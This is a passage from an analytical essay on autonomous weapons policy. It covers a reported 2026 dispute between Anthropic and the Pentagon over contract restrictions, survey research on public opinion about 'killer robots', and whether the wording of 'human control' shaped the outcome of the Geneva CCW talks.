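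The same kind of dispute arose in 2026 over a contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, wanted to restrict the use of its technology for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon resisted those additional restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute, while a resulting agreement with OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, referred to existing policy requirements for human control. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" requires someone to decide whether a loitering munition with an abort command is fully autonomous. "Any lawful use" avoids that question but leaves the buyer to judge, at least at first, what is lawful. If the OpenAI agreement described current policy as human control, it used a term that the American delegation in Geneva had refused in March.

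### What survey experiments have tested

Campaigns and governments usually hope to influence opinion through the words they choose. A survey experiment can test whether the wording works by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the same question and comparing their answers.

Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two such experiments with Americans. Respondents were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to support using them to protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on the situation, so a poll that asks about the weapons in the abstract can mislead. However, his experiments varied the reasons for having the weapons, not the words used for the human role.

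*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a 2018 study by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, examined American opinion on "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed robots tended to be more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide, because people choose their own films, and those who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The finding suggests why campaigners might like the term "killer robots", but it doesn't show how much the term itself changes anyone's mind.

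In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed a large sample of Americans to find out which concerns shape opinion on autonomous weapons. Support depended significantly on whether people thought these weapons were more or less prone to mistakes than weapons with a human operator. They found limited evidence that worries about human dignity drive opposition.

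None of the three studies asked some people about "human control" and others about a "commander's intent", so their results can only suggest what such a test might find. Someone who reads that a weapon carries out its commander's intent may assume that it rarely makes mistakes, while someone who reads that humans have less control over it may assume that it often does. If beliefs about errors affect support, as Rosendorf and colleagues found, the two phrases could push opinion in opposite directions even when they describe the same weapon.

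A direct test of whether wording changes opinion would have to keep the facts the same. Two groups could read the same description of a loitering munition, including its search area, error rate and abort command. One group would also read that people "keep control" of it, and the other that it "carries out the commander's intent". Two more groups could each read one of these phrases without the description. If the wording changed opinion only in the groups without the description, people had probably been using the phrases to guess at the facts.

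A survey would need a large sample to detect small effects. If about half the public supports the weapon, it would take roughly 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points. A survey of 1,000 people split into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

Even if the choice of terms had a large effect on the public, that would be little evidence of its effect on diplomats. A delegate in Geneva has instructions, lawyers and weeks to study a text, and is unlikely to read "carries out the commander's intent" as a claim about how often a weapon makes errors.

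### Whether words decided the diplomatic result

There is strong evidence that wording changes the scope of a rule, since anyone can apply two versions to the same weapon and compare the results. A description based on purpose would let a manufacturer exempt a munition that a description based on capability covers. The claim that wording also caused the outcome in Geneva needs different evidence, about what governments would have done if the words had been different.

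Russia and the United States give a reason to doubt that the choice of terms shapes rules, because both opposed binding rules while taking opposite views of the term "human control". The United States refused the term. Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that human control over these weapons is an important part of complying with IHL, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves.

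The consensus rule offers a simpler explanation for the lack of a negotiating mandate. By November, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, enough to win a majority vote. Under consensus, however, a few determined governments could block a mandate whatever the draft called the human role. Efforts to get a mandate also failed in 2021, before the GGE was debating the phrase "control and human judgment", and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible.

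The wording probably did more to help the GGE agree on its report. Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" in earlier talks and supported the new word order. It might have accepted the report without the change, since delegations often accept texts they have complained about.

Turkey said more explicitly that certain qualifiers in the recommendations were essential for it to join the consensus, and that it joined on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. A government may exaggerate its conditions to get them met, but Turkey's statement is still the most direct evidence that wording affected the agreement. The wording mainly concerned whether the text would bind anyone, and only indirectly whether people control their weapons.
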